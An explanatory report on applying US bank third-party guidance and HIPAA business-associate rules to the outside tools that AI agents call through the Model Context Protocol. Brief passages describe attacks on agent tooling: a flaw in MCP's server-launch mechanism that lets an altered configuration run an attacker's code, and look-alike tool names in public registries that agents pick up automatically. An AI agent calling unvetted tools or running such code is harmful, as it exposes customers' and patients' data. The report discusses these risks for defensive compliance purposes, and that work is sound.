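# Applying third-party and subcontractor risk rules in finance and healthcare to AI agent tools

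## What is an agent tool, and what is a third-party rule?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling other software as it goes. Each function it can call is a tool, which sits outside the model and reads data or takes an action, such as looking up a loan balance or booking an appointment. Many tools run on other companies' computers, so when a bank or hospital uses an agent, details about its customers or patients can reach organisations that the bank or hospital has never dealt with.

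Banks and hospitals have handed work to outside companies for decades, and three sets of rules on this are the obvious candidates to cover agent tools. US bank regulators issued joint guidance in 2023 on banks' third parties. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires US healthcare providers and health plans to sign contracts with companies that handle patient information for them. The Reserve Bank of India has directions on outsourcing by the banks it supervises. These rules are broadly written for suppliers that somebody chose, checked and signed a contract with. An agent can send data to a company in under a second, possibly without anyone having done any of those things first.

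### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces output; it cannot open a database. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model plus surrounding software that runs a loop. The model plans a step, the software turns the model's output into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. The study counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop.

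Most developers now have a common way to plug tools into the loop, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the "de facto standard" for communication among AI-driven services. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. When the protocol's maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Not every agent uses MCP, but its vocabulary is also convenient for describing those that don't.

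Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that staff or customers use. It holds the conversation, controls which connections are allowed and enforces rules on consent. A server (here, a "tool server") is a program that offers tools. The host runs one client for each tool server, and that client communicates only with that server.

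According to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, a local tool server typically runs on the user's own machine, while a remote one runs on the infrastructure of the service that offers it, and the client reaches it over the web. The NSA advises organisations to always prefer a local server for private data, because that lowers the risk of leaks. The advice is sound, but "local" describes only where the program runs. A local server may only forward each request to an outside company, in which case the data still leaves the organisation.

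### One tool call from start to finish

In an invented example, a bank uses an agent to service loans. A borrower writes that her employer has cut her shifts and asks to pay two weeks late this month. The bank's policy requires a check on her current earnings. One of the agent's tools belongs to an income-verification company, which runs its own remote tool server.

The call begins before the borrower has written anything specific to it. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, the client asks the server for its list of tools, and the server replies with a definition of each one: a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, meaning a formal statement of which pieces of information the tool accepts and which it requires. The income tool might require a full name, a date of birth and an employer. The host puts these definitions in front of the model along with the borrower's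 message. (A server may change its list later, which creates a consent problem of its own.)

Next the model selects a tool. MCP calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on the conversation, without a programmer having written a rule such as "if the borrower mentions lost income, check earnings". The model also fills in the arguments, which are the values sent to the tool. It takes these from its context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation and everything that earlier tools have returned. If the schema includes an open field such as "reason for request", the model can put a sentence about the borrower's circumstances in it, and the company will receive that too.

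The client then sends the request to the tool server, and a person may or may not see it first. Under the specification, a human "should" always be able to refuse a call, and the application "should" show the user the arguments before sending them. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, which a developer can set aside for a good reason. The law firm Pillsbury therefore warns clients in *MCP Connectors* that human approval is an option in MCP, not the default.

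The server carries out the request, often by querying another system, and returns a result. Under the current version, it may instead respond by requesting more input, such as a missing identifier, and the client then repeats the call with that input attached. The client may therefore send out more data than the first request contained.

Finally, the client adds the result, which includes the borrower's earnings, to the model's working text, which already contains her message and loan history. The model reads all of this text when it plans the next step, and any of it can end up in the arguments of the next call, which goes to a different company's tool.

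### Who can see the data on the way

That was one request about one borrower, and up to four kinds of outside organisation may have handled part of it.

The agent's supplier is the first company to consider if it hosts the application as an online service, because it then holds the whole conversation and every result. If the bank runs the application on its own machines, the supplier may see nothing.

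The model provider usually sees nearly as much, since the working text has to reach the model each time it runs. Under MCP's design principles, tool servers should receive only the context they need, not the full conversation, and should not be able to see into one another. Those principles don't cover the company that runs the model. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of the firms it surveyed use workflows built on external foundation models. According to a legal explainer on Mondaq, query results may stay in chat histories and logs under the AI vendor's retention settings. If they do, the institution has a second copy of its data outside its own deletion schedule and access controls.

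In principle, the operator of the tool server sees only the arguments and whatever it asks for afterwards. The NSA warns that in practice a client can share information too freely, exposing it to several servers.

The last part is the service behind the tool server. The income-verification company may query a payroll processor, which may rent its database from a cloud company. MCP governs only the exchange between client and server. A tool's definition has no field for the legal name of the company that runs the tool, or for the names of that company's suppliers.

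Tool names can also leak smaller amounts of information. Since July 2026, the tool's name has travelled in a header, a label on the outside of the web request, so that gateways can route and authorise traffic without opening the message. A clinic can use this to block unapproved tools at its own gateway. But any intermediary that can read the header can also see from a name like "book_oncology_visit" that the request concerns an oncology visit.

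### Five ways to connect a tool

Whether a third-party rule applies to a tool depends mainly on who runs the tool and who has an agreement with that operator, and less on what the tool does. The table applies the five types of connection to two invented cases, the bank's loan-servicing agent and a clinic's agent that books and moves patients' appointments.

| Connection type | Bank's loan-servicing agent | Clinic's scheduling agent | Who has an agreement with the tool's operator |
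|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In-house tool | Reads the balance from the bank's own loan ledger | Reads free slots from the clinic's own calendar | No outside operator |
| 2. Outside software that the institution runs itself | A licensed program on the bank's machines reads figures off payslips | An open-source connector on the clinic's machines opens the patient record | No outside operator; the institution has a software licence |
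| 3. Remote tool under the institution's own contract | An income-verification company confirms earnings | A messaging company texts reminders to patients | The institution |
| 4. Tool added by the agent's supplier | A translation company translates a borrower's letter | A transcription company turns a patient's phone call into text | The supplier |
| 5. Tool that the agent chooses at run time | A tool from a public registry values the borrower's car | A tool from a public registry estimates travel time from the patient's home | Nobody, in advance |

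The first and third types are familiar. A bank that buys income checks has bought a service, and it matters little that an agent places the order. The second type is easy to misjudge because software on the clinic's own machine can still forward data to its maker or to someone else. If it does, the connection works like a remote tool and should be treated as one. Mondaq advises companies to ask where each server runs, who maintains it, and where the data goes when a user runs a query, including any intermediaries. The answers are enough to place most tools in the table.

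With the fourth type, the institution starts to lose track of which companies are involved. Pillsbury points out that one workflow can involve a model from one vendor, a connector from another, a data source and the user who made the request, which makes it hard to assign responsibility when something breaks. The clinic in the table signed one contract, with its agent's supplier, and may not learn about the transcription company unless the supplier mentions it.

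The fifth type is technically possible, even in a regulated business. The NSA lists agents' ability to call new tools at run time on their own as one of MCP's risks. It also reports that some MCP software automatically looks up tool names in public registries, and that attackers have exploited this by giving their tools the same names as legitimate ones. An institution can switch these lookups off, but if it hasn't, it may have type-five connections that it never decided to have.

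Reid and colleagues see the same loss of control where agents deal with other agents. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can impose its own controls. Once its agents share an environment with those of other organisations, it depends partly on common rules, and on the open internet it depends on infrastructure that no central authority governs. Their study is about agents, but the reasoning also applies to tools. With each step away from type one, another party takes over one more control.

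### How many banks and clinics use agents

Finance has moved past the experimental stage with agents, but surveys differ on how far. In the Cambridge survey, 52% of financial firms worldwide were adopting agents in some form by April 2026, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Adoption was 57% among financial technology companies and 45% among traditional institutions. Large US banks reported higher adoption in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), conducted in April and May among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. In that survey, 39% of banks had deployed agents and another 51% were piloting them. But EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* cites a survey by the trade publication American Banker in which only 18% of banking leaders said their bank was actively deploying agents. Bank size probably explains part of the difference, and loose use of the word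 "agent" may explain some of the rest.

The loan-servicing case is close to uses that banks report. In a Capgemini survey cited by Banking Dive, 75% of banks named customer service as a use for agents, and three in five named loan processing and customer onboarding.

Healthcare started later. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* reports research with The Health Management Academy, published in January 2026, in which 43% of responding US health system executives were testing agents and 3% had them in live workflows. By the autumn, a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials by the security company Imprivata had found agents in production at 28% of organisations and being piloted or tested at 44% (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). Some of that increase in live use is surely real growth, but the two surveys questioned different people, and Imprivata,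 which sells security products, has a commercial interest in the size of the problem.

The Imprivata figure that matters most for third-party rules is that 72% of respondents said AI tools or agents go into use at least sometimes without formal approval from the IT department (Gliadkovskaya, 2026, *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*). This is the share of organisations where it happens at all, not the share of tools that skip approval. Unapproved use matters because an organisation cannot check a supplier it doesn't know it has. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an automated note-taker from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there.

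### Why regulators follow work that leaves the institution

A bank remains responsible for work it pays another company to do. Otherwise, it could shed any duty by outsourcing it. In their joint guidance, published in the Federal Register (2023), the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency state that using third parties does not "diminish or remove" a bank's responsibilities. WBK's *Agencies Issue Risk Management Guidance for Third-Party Relationships* explains that an activity must be safe, sound and lawful whether the bank performs it internally or through someone else. Pillsbury applies the same logic to agents, saying that "The AI did it" is no defence and that privacy law has no exemption for cases where a model, rather than an employee, accessed the data.

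A third party is another organisation that the institution has a business arrangement with. The income-verification company is a third party to the bank. A subcontractor is an organisation that the third party uses to deliver its service, so the payroll processor that the company queries is a subcontractor. The bank has no contract with the payroll processor and normally cannot enforce the one between the processor and the company.

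Regulators deal with this distance through flow-down, the duty to put the restrictions of one contract into the next contract in the chain. Suppose the clinic's contract forbids its agent's supplier to use patient information for advertising. The supplier must then bind the transcription company to the same restriction, and the transcription company must bind anyone it passes the recordings to. The clinic negotiates only once, but a weak contract anywhere in the chain weakens the protection, and the clinic rarely sees the later contracts.

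HIPAA has the most explicit version. It defines a "business associate" as an organisation that "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" protected health information (PHI), the identifiable patient information that the law covers, on behalf of a provider or health plan (Bricker Graydon, *HIPAA Regulations*). Subcontractors that handle PHI are also business associates. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Who is a HIPAA business associate?*, any company whose work fits the definition has a business associate's obligations and must also sign a contract. A transcription company that handles PHI is therefore bound by HIPAA even if no contract was signed.

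### Rules that bind and guidance that does not

HIPAA's regulations have the force of law. A provider that lets a business associate handle PHI without the required contract violates them, even if no harm follows. Even with a contract in place, a provider is out of compliance if it knew of a pattern of material breaches by its business associate and did not take reasonable steps to stop them, according to the text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The US health department also publishes explanatory material, such as HHS's *Business Associates*, but the regulations would be binding without it. The Reserve Bank of India's directions are likewise binding on the banks they address.

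The US bank regulators' 2023 document is supervisory guidance. It explains how supervisors think about a risk and which practices they consider sound, but it does not create a legal duty. Guidance can have very little force. In April 2026, the same three agencies revised their guidance on the risks of the models that banks use for decisions. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the agencies said that the new text sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance with it will not bring supervisory criticism. They were describing only their model risk guidance, so it would be a mistake to apply the statement to their third-party guidance.

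In practice, guidance and binding rules differ less than it sounds, because guidance usually describes how to meet binding duties. A US bank must operate safely and obey consumer and privacy law even without guidance on third parties. The difference matters when an official finds an unvetted tool server. If the server received patient information on a clinic's behalf without a signed contract, the missing contract is itself the violation. A bank examiner who finds a loan-servicing agent using such a server without a contract has to connect the problem to an unsafe practice or a broken law.

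## Does US bank guidance cover an agent's tools?

The 2023 US bank guidance on third parties covers most of an agent's tools, even though it contains nothing specific to AI. Its definition of a third party includes almost any company that runs a tool for a bank. The rest of the guidance is harder to apply, because much of it concerns what a bank does before working with a company, and an agent may pick a company and send it data in the same second.

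### What counts as a third party

The three federal agencies issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* on 6 June 2023. In the Federal Reserve's text, the guidance applies to any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise". A relationship may exist without a contract or payment. The agencies explain in a footnote that they mean "business arrangement" broadly, giving examples such as outsourced services, payment processing, consultants, referral arrangements and joint ventures.

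Developers often connect a tool by accepting standard terms on a website, sometimes for free. Under this definition, the bank's relationship with the tool's operator isn't exempt from the guidance just because nobody in the purchasing department signed anything or because software placed the order.

The definition applies only when the bank has some arrangement with another entity. The agencies wrote that a relationship "may exist" without a contract, but gave no test for when it does. This vagueness matters little for ordinary suppliers, but a lot for free software and for tools that an agent chooses itself.

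### From planning to termination

The guidance divides a relationship into five stages. In the loan-servicing example, the bank would first plan what it wants from income checks and consider what could go wrong, including what borrower data the income-verification company would receive. It would then carry out due diligence to find out whether the company can do the job. The agencies list fourteen topics for due diligence, including the company's finances, information security and reliance on subcontractors.

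The guidance lists seventeen topics for the contract, including limits on the use of customer data, notice of security breaches, and audits. The bank then monitors the company for as long as the contract runs. When the relationship ends, the bank recovers its data or makes sure the company destroys it, and closes the connections.

How much of this a bank does for a supplier depends on the risk. It does the most for "critical activities", which could expose the bank to significant risk if the third party fails, or significantly affect its customers, finances or operations. Each bank decides which activities qualify. An income check that helps decide whether a borrower gets two extra weeks could well qualify because of its effect on the customer, while a tool that converts dates into weekdays needs hardly any attention.

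The agencies write that experience with a company is not an adequate substitute for due diligence, which a bank should tailor to the specific activity. Suppose a bank has bought income checks from the same company for years, but only for new loan applications. That experience is not enough to decide whether an agent may request a check during a conversation about hardship, when the agent fills in an open text field and perhaps no employee reads the request first.

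Small toolmakers may have no audit reports and only a short history. The guidance allows for this, but the bank should record what it could not find out and consider how to make up for it, for instance by using other information, adding controls or choosing a different company.

### How far down the chain a bank must look

For a subcontractor such as the payroll processor, the bank mainly examines the company it deals with directly. It looks at how much work that company subcontracts, how it chooses its subcontractors, and how it ensures that their controls work. The contract can require the company to notify the bank of new subcontractors or to get the bank's consent. Where subcontracting is integral to the service, the agencies suggest more detailed terms, such as reports on the subcontractor's performance and audit results.

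The guidance does not say how far down the chain of subcontractors a bank's oversight must extend, and banks would like a limit. Four trade groups for banks and financial technology companies asked the agencies to set one in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), published in May. The report followed a roundtable with banks, regulators and technology companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Anthropic. The groups want a bank to assess how well its direct supplier manages subcontractors and to make sure that its expectations pass down the chain, without having to supervise every company further down. Roundtable participants said that a bank would sometimes face legal obstacles even in asking to see the contract between its supplier and a subcontractor.

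The trade groups' members gain from a duty that stops at the first company. Still, their request is close to how flow-down already works, and it makes sense for a payroll processor that stays the same for years. It suits agents less well, because an agent's supplier can add a translation tool that receives borrowers' letters the next day, and a yearly review of the supplier's procedures won't catch it. The groups partly concede this, writing that the relationships among banks' suppliers now change continuously, often with limited visibility to the bank, and that point-in-time checks are no longer enough on their own.

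### The binding rules behind the guidance

The guidance is not binding, so its force comes from the laws underlying it. The broadest of these is the federal safety and soundness statute, which applies to everything a bank does.

The customer-information security standards are more useful for agent tools because they are more specific. The agencies issued them under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law whose subjects include financial privacy. The standards are mandatory despite being formally titled "guidelines", and an agency can order a bank to comply. A bank must use due diligence in selecting its service providers, require them by contract to protect customer information, and monitor them where its own risk assessment shows a need. For this purpose, a service provider is a company that gets access to customer information through services it provides directly to the bank.

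The guidance lets a bank decide whether it needs a written contract, but these standards require one if the income-verification company receives borrowers' names and dates of birth. The standards cover only companies that serve the bank "directly". A translation company that works for the agent's supplier serves the bank indirectly, so the bank's binding duty is to have a suitable contract with the supplier.

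The Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within thirty days of signing the contract or of the start of the service, whichever comes first. Congress wrote the list of covered services with cheque sorting and bookkeeping in mind, but the list ends with "similar functions", which arguably include an income check.

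In practice, the guidance has had more force than its non-binding status suggests. Examiners review how a bank manages its third parties, and their findings can affect the bank's supervisory rating. Some banks told the Consumer Bankers Association that examiners had treated the guidance as firm requirements, and that strictness varied by agency, region and individual examiner.

Examiners now have less room to do that. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule that directs examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets standards for Matters Requiring Attention, which are formal criticisms that a bank must address. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) calls the result a higher bar. A tool that leaks the details of forty borrowers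 will rarely threaten a bank's finances, so an examiner who wants to act on the leak will probably need to show a violation of law. That makes the security standards more important than the guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct needed oversight of growing AI-enabled risks.

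### The five connection types in loan servicing

The in-house tool that reads a loan balance involves no third party if the ledger is also in-house. Many small US banks rent their core systems from a technology company. For them, the balance lookup is a remote tool under their own contract with that company, which they should already have on their list of third parties.

The guidance covers the income-verification company just as clearly, because the company provides an outsourced service under its own contract with the bank. All five stages apply. With an agent, however, the company can change what its tool server offers without changing the contract. If it adds a tool that returns a borrower's full employment history, the bank should do more due diligence before its agent uses that tool, because the original review covered earnings checks. The bank will know to do this only if it monitors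 the list of tools as well as the company.

The translation company, which the agent's supplier added, is a subcontractor, so the Federal Reserve text covers it through the supplier. The definition is broad enough to argue that the company also has its own arrangement with the bank, since the bank's agent sent it a letter from the bank's borrower. But the agencies treat subcontractors separately because the bank has no direct relationship with them, which weighs against that reading. The bank should ask the supplier which tools it has added and how it vets them, and the contract should bar the supplier and the translation company from using borrowers' letters for anything except the service.

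#### Free software that the bank runs itself

In the loan-servicing example, a licensed program on the bank's machines reads figures off payslips. The bank bought the program from a company, so it has a business arrangement with that seller. The guidance includes advice for software purchases, such as setting up an escrow agreement that gives the bank access to the source code if the seller goes bankrupt.

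If the bank replaces that program with a free one that volunteers maintain, the stronger argument is that the volunteers are not a third party. They perform no service for the bank and may not know that it exists. They may not form an organisation that the bank could question or negotiate with, and there is no relationship to terminate, so most of the guidance would have no one to apply to. The weaker argument is that they are a third party, because the definition requires neither payment nor a signed contract, and an open-source licence is a kind of agreement.

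The free program is better treated as part of the bank's own systems, for which the bank is fully responsible under safety-and-soundness law. The bank then has to do the work a supplier would otherwise do, such as testing the code and watching for security fixes. If the bank buys support for the program from a company, or if the program forwards payslips to an outside server, an outside company is involved and the guidance applies.

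#### Tools that the agent chooses at run time

The agent searches a public registry and finds a tool that estimates the value of the borrower's car. It's unclear whether the bank now has a business arrangement with whoever runs the tool. One call to a free tool looks much like an employee looking up a car price on a public website, which doesn't make the website the bank's third party. But an outside company has just done part of the bank's work, and the definition doesn't require a contract.

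The answer probably depends on what the agent sent. If it sent only the vehicle's make, model and mileage, the call was a lookup. If it also sent the borrower's name and loan number, the bank has given customer information to an outside company that provides it a service. The security standards then require due diligence and a contract, and the bank has neither. If the valuation also counts as a service under the Bank Service Company Act, the bank's thirty days to notify its regulator began with that call.

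Scaling checks to risk helps only a little here. A bank may reasonably decide that some calls are harmless enough to need almost no checks, but somebody still has to make that decision, and set limits on the data, before the agent makes the call, because the guidance places planning and due diligence before the relationship begins.

The guidance can cover tools that an agent picks for itself, but a bank can hardly follow it while the agent chooses freely. The practical remedy is to limit the agent to a list of tools the bank has already approved. The bank loses some flexibility, but each tool on the list is then an ordinary, vetted third-party tool.

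### Who answers for a flaw in MCP

The problem of free software also arises with MCP itself. American Banker's *Unpatched AI flaw poses risk to banking sector* describes research that OX Security published on 15 April 2026. MCP has a standard mechanism for starting a tool server on the agent's machine. In Anthropic's published code, this mechanism runs whatever command its configuration contains. An attacker who alters the configuration can therefore run their own code on that machine.

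OX demonstrated working attacks on six live platforms. It counted more than 150 million downloads of affected code and about 7,000 publicly accessible vulnerable servers, and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in total. That estimate comes from a security vendor, but other researchers had already disclosed variants of the same flaw.

Anthropic declined to change the underlying code. According to OX, it called the behaviour expected and said developers are responsible for keeping unsafe input away from the mechanism. A bank that builds its own agent is the developer. American Banker concludes that banks using MCP bear the risk whatever Anthropic decides. It treats a protocol's maintainers like a cloud provider under the 2023 guidance, which says that using a third party does not diminish a bank's responsibility.

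The conclusion is right, but the guidance is a slightly awkward basis for it, since a bank that downloads free code from Anthropic may have no business arrangement with Anthropic. The bank is still responsible, because it must run its own systems safely wherever the code came from. Likewise, the binding rule on incidents would require the bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours if an attack through MCP caused a serious enough disruption, whoever wrote the faulty code.

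A bank with a supplier contract can demand a fix for the flaw or leave the supplier, but a bank using free code without such an arrangement has to protect itself. For example, it can restrict which programs the agent's software may start and isolate tool servers from its other systems. The flaw also complicates the NSA's advice to prefer local tool servers for private data, because it is in the mechanism that starts those servers.

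No US bank regulator had commented publicly on MCP's risks when American Banker wrote about the flaw. At least one US bank, Grasshopper Bank in New York, was already using the protocol. A more recent framework for examiners, available on the OCC's website (OCC, 2026), covers banks' use of highly advanced AI and includes a section on vendors.

### Why the model risk guidance leaves out agents

Two days after OX published its research, the agencies issued their revised guidance on model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) announced the change, and the Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2. The revised guidance excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

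Regulators have signalled that generative AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, according to Stanley (2026) in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. Stanley argues that banks must still address the risks. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, notes that federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI and argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. A bank using an agent therefore has to work from its general duty to manage risk, the laws that apply to the activity, and the third-party guidance.

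Model risk guidance excludes agents, but that does not remove tool companies from third-party guidance. Model risk guidance is about whether a model's output is sound, whereas third-party guidance is about which outside companies do a bank's work and receive its data. The exclusion also may not cover every model that an agent's tools use. If the car-valuation tool uses a conventional statistical model and the bank relies on its figures, model risk guidance may apply to that model even though it doesn't apply to the agent that called it.

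### The proposed replacement

On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) proposed new guidance to replace the 2023 guidance. They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in effect, but the agencies plan to rescind it once they adopt the new guidance.

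The proposal contains fewer instructions than the 2023 guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it would replace the five stages with four components: identifying risks, overseeing them in proportion, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and governance. It would also remove the long lists of topics for contracts and monitoring, and it would cover credit unions. None of the main changes the law firm lists is aimed specifically at AI or subcontractors, but the proposal would probably still affect subcontractors, because much of the 2023 guidance on them is in the lists that would be removed.

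"Critical activities" would disappear too. Banks would instead concentrate on "higher-risk" relationships, meaning those that, if disrupted, could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or, with material likelihood, to material harm to the bank's financial condition. This test suits a payment processor that stops working, but it is awkward for agent tools, such as a translation tool that works perfectly and keeps a copy of every letter. Significant effects on customers, which can make an activity critical under the 2023 text, would no longer count separately. A leak of customer information could still qualify as a violation of law, so the binding security standards would again matter more than the guidance.

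Examiners would also take account of a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its own risks, and a departure from the guidance would not by itself be grounds for supervisory action. The agencies gave banks much the same assurance about model risk in April. A bank could also decide not to keep extensive inventories of limited-risk relationships, such as those for clerical tasks, which would leave examiners with less to review. Many agent tools look clerical, such as one that translates a letter, and recognizing their risks requires some knowledge of what information they receive.

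In May, the trade groups asked the agencies to keep the 2023 guidance, including its detailed expectations, and to train examiners to apply it more flexibly. The agencies have gone against them on the detail. The groups wanted to keep it because they said it gives banks bargaining power. Banks told the Consumer Bankers Association that they often can't get information, audit rights or contract terms from dominant cloud and AI companies, and that pointing to a specific passage in the guidance helps. One participant said that changes like the exclusion of AI from the model risk guidance could weaken banks' third-party programmes. The groups' argument deserves some weight, since industry groups more often ask regulators for less detail.

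The agencies also have a reasonable case. They acknowledge that readers have taken the 2023 guidance to discourage work with newer companies, and many toolmakers are new. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors make up for a short operating history or a refusal to allow site visits. The 2023 guidance already let banks work around such gaps, so the difference is partly in tone, which still matters to a cautious compliance department.

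Certification could give banks some of the information they struggle to get from individual suppliers. The trade groups support it, and the FDIC has drawn up a plan for a body called BISDO that would certify banks' suppliers. According to the law firm Clark Hill, all banks could use the certification in their third-party programmes, and small banks would benefit most. Software can check a certificate in the time an agent takes to choose a tool, which is too short for due diligence. But a general certificate for the income-verification company wouldn't show whether its tool is suitable for a conversation about a borrower's lost shifts, so the bank would still have to decide that.

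## Does HIPAA cover an agent's tools?

HIPAA covers any company that runs a tool for a clinic if the tool handles PHI, and it also covers any subcontractors that receive the PHI. The US bank guidance leaves open how far down the chain of subcontractors a bank must look, whereas HIPAA applies no matter how many companies the PHI passes through. Each company needs a written contract before it receives the data, which is difficult because the standard contracts that AI companies offer to clinics leave out most of the outside tools an agent can call.

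### What makes a company a business associate

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020) gives the full test for a business associate. Besides handling PHI on the clinic's behalf, the company must be outside the clinic's workforce and do the work for an activity that HIPAA regulates, such as billing, data analysis or practice management. Lawyers, accountants and consultants also qualify if their services involve PHI.

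In the scheduling example, the messaging company receives a patient's name, phone number and appointment time. Health information is PHI if it relates to a person's health, care or payment for care and either identifies the person or could reasonably be used to identify them. An appointment is part of a patient's care, so a reminder that says only "see you on Tuesday at three" is PHI when it is linked to the patient's phone number, even though it mentions no illness.

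A business associate acts "on behalf of" the clinic, so a company that receives PHI for its own purposes, such as advertising, is not one. The clinic then needs another legal ground for sending the data, such as the patient's authorisation, and sending it without one violates HIPAA.

According to Jones Day's *HHS Releases Guidance* (2019), whether a company is a business associate has not depended on a signed contract since HHS, the US health department, revised the regulations in 2013. So a toolmaker can't avoid HIPAA by not signing one. If a clinic's agent sends it PHI and it does the work for the clinic, a disclaimer in its terms of service does not settle whether it is a business associate either.

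HHS extended the definition to subcontractors in the same revision. Some commenters had asked HHS to exclude subcontractors that have no routine access to PHI or never look at it, according to the rulemaking text that Bricker Graydon reproduces. HHS didn't adopt that limit, and defined a subcontractor as someone to whom a business associate "delegates a function, activity, or service". The word "delegates" matters for agent tools because it is often unclear whether the clinic or its supplier chose a particular tool.

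### How the contracts pass down the chain

Four provisions set up the chain. Sections 164.502(e) and 164.504(e) belong to the Privacy Rule, which covers PHI in any form. Sections 164.308(b) and 164.314(a) belong to the Security Rule, which covers electronic PHI. An agent's tool calls are electronic, so both rules apply, but one contract can satisfy both.

The clinic starts the chain. Under section 164.502(e), it may let the agent's supplier handle PHI only after getting satisfactory assurance, in a written contract, that the supplier will protect it. Section 164.504(e) specifies what the contract must contain. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) breaks this down into ten requirements. The contract must:

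1. set out how the supplier may and must use and disclose PHI;
2. forbid all other uses and disclosures, unless the law requires them;
3. require safeguards, including compliance with the Security Rule for electronic PHI;
4. require the supplier to report any use or disclosure that the contract doesn't allow, including breaches;
5. require the supplier to provide PHI when patients ask for copies, corrections or an account of who received it;
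6. hold the supplier to the Privacy Rule wherever it carries out one of the clinic's own duties under that rule;
7. open the supplier's relevant books and records to HHS;
8. require the supplier to return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible;
9. require the supplier to bind any subcontractor with access to PHI to the same restrictions and conditions; and
10. let the clinic end the contract if the supplier violates a material term.

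Under the ninth requirement, the flow-down duty, the supplier's contract with its transcription company must meet the same ten requirements, and so must the transcription company's contract with any cloud company that stores its recordings. Section 164.314(a) of the Security Rule, as Bricker Graydon reproduces it, similarly requires each company to agree to follow the Rule and report security incidents. The same terms apply between a business associate and its subcontractor.

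A business associate can give a subcontractor fewer permissions than it has itself, but not more. HHS advises the parties to specify whether a business associate may remove identifying details from PHI ("de-identify" it) and how it may use the result. This matters to AI companies because HIPAA doesn't restrict properly de-identified data, and recordings of patients' calls are useful for training speech models. If the clinic's contract forbids the supplier to de-identify recordings, the supplier can't let the transcription company do so.

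Section 164.502(e) explicitly says that the clinic itself doesn't have to sign anything with the transcription company. This makes sense because the supplier chose the transcription company, pays it and can drop it. But none of the ten requirements obliges the supplier to tell the clinic which subcontractors it uses, so the clinic should negotiate for a list.

### Who is liable when a contract is missing

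HHS can penalise a business associate directly, but only on certain grounds. It lists ten, including using or disclosing PHI in ways the rules don't permit, failing to comply with the Security Rule, and failing to notify the clinic or business associate above it of a breach. HHS can also penalise a business associate that has no agreement with a subcontractor handling PHI, or that knows of a subcontractor's material breach and takes no reasonable steps to deal with it.

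Mondaq's *OCR Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates Under HIPAA* points out that the list doesn't include a business associate's failure to sign a contract with the provider it serves. In practice, the company that sends the data down the chain is mainly responsible for a missing contract. The clinic is responsible for its contract with the supplier, the supplier for its contract with the transcription company, and so on. Every company in the chain is still liable for its own misuse of PHI.

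According to McDonald Hopkins, a clinic can also be liable for its supplier's mistakes if the supplier is legally the clinic's agent and was acting within the scope of that role. "Agent" here is the legal term for someone who acts for another, not a software agent. Providers can sue a supplier that breaks their agreement, and they can include a clause that makes the supplier cover their losses (Jones Day, 2019).

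HHS has enforced the contract requirement in settlements with two providers. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina agreed to pay $750,000 after giving a company the X-ray films and related information of 17,300 patients without ever signing a business associate agreement. The company had promised to digitise the images in exchange for the silver in the films. In 2017 the Center for Children's Digestive Health, a small practice in Illinois, paid $31,000. FileFax had stored records for the practice since 2003, but neither side could produce a signed agreement from before October 2015. HHS came across the practice while investigating FileFax.

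Neither case involved an AI agent, but the Illinois case suggests that an investigation of one popular toolmaker could lead HHS to every clinic whose agent has called its tool. HHS also pursues technology suppliers themselves. Mondaq describes a $100,000 settlement with a company that provided software and electronic medical record services, although that case concerned alleged violations of the Privacy and Security Rules rather than a missing contract.

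### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA has several exceptions, and some toolmakers will be tempted to claim the wrong one.

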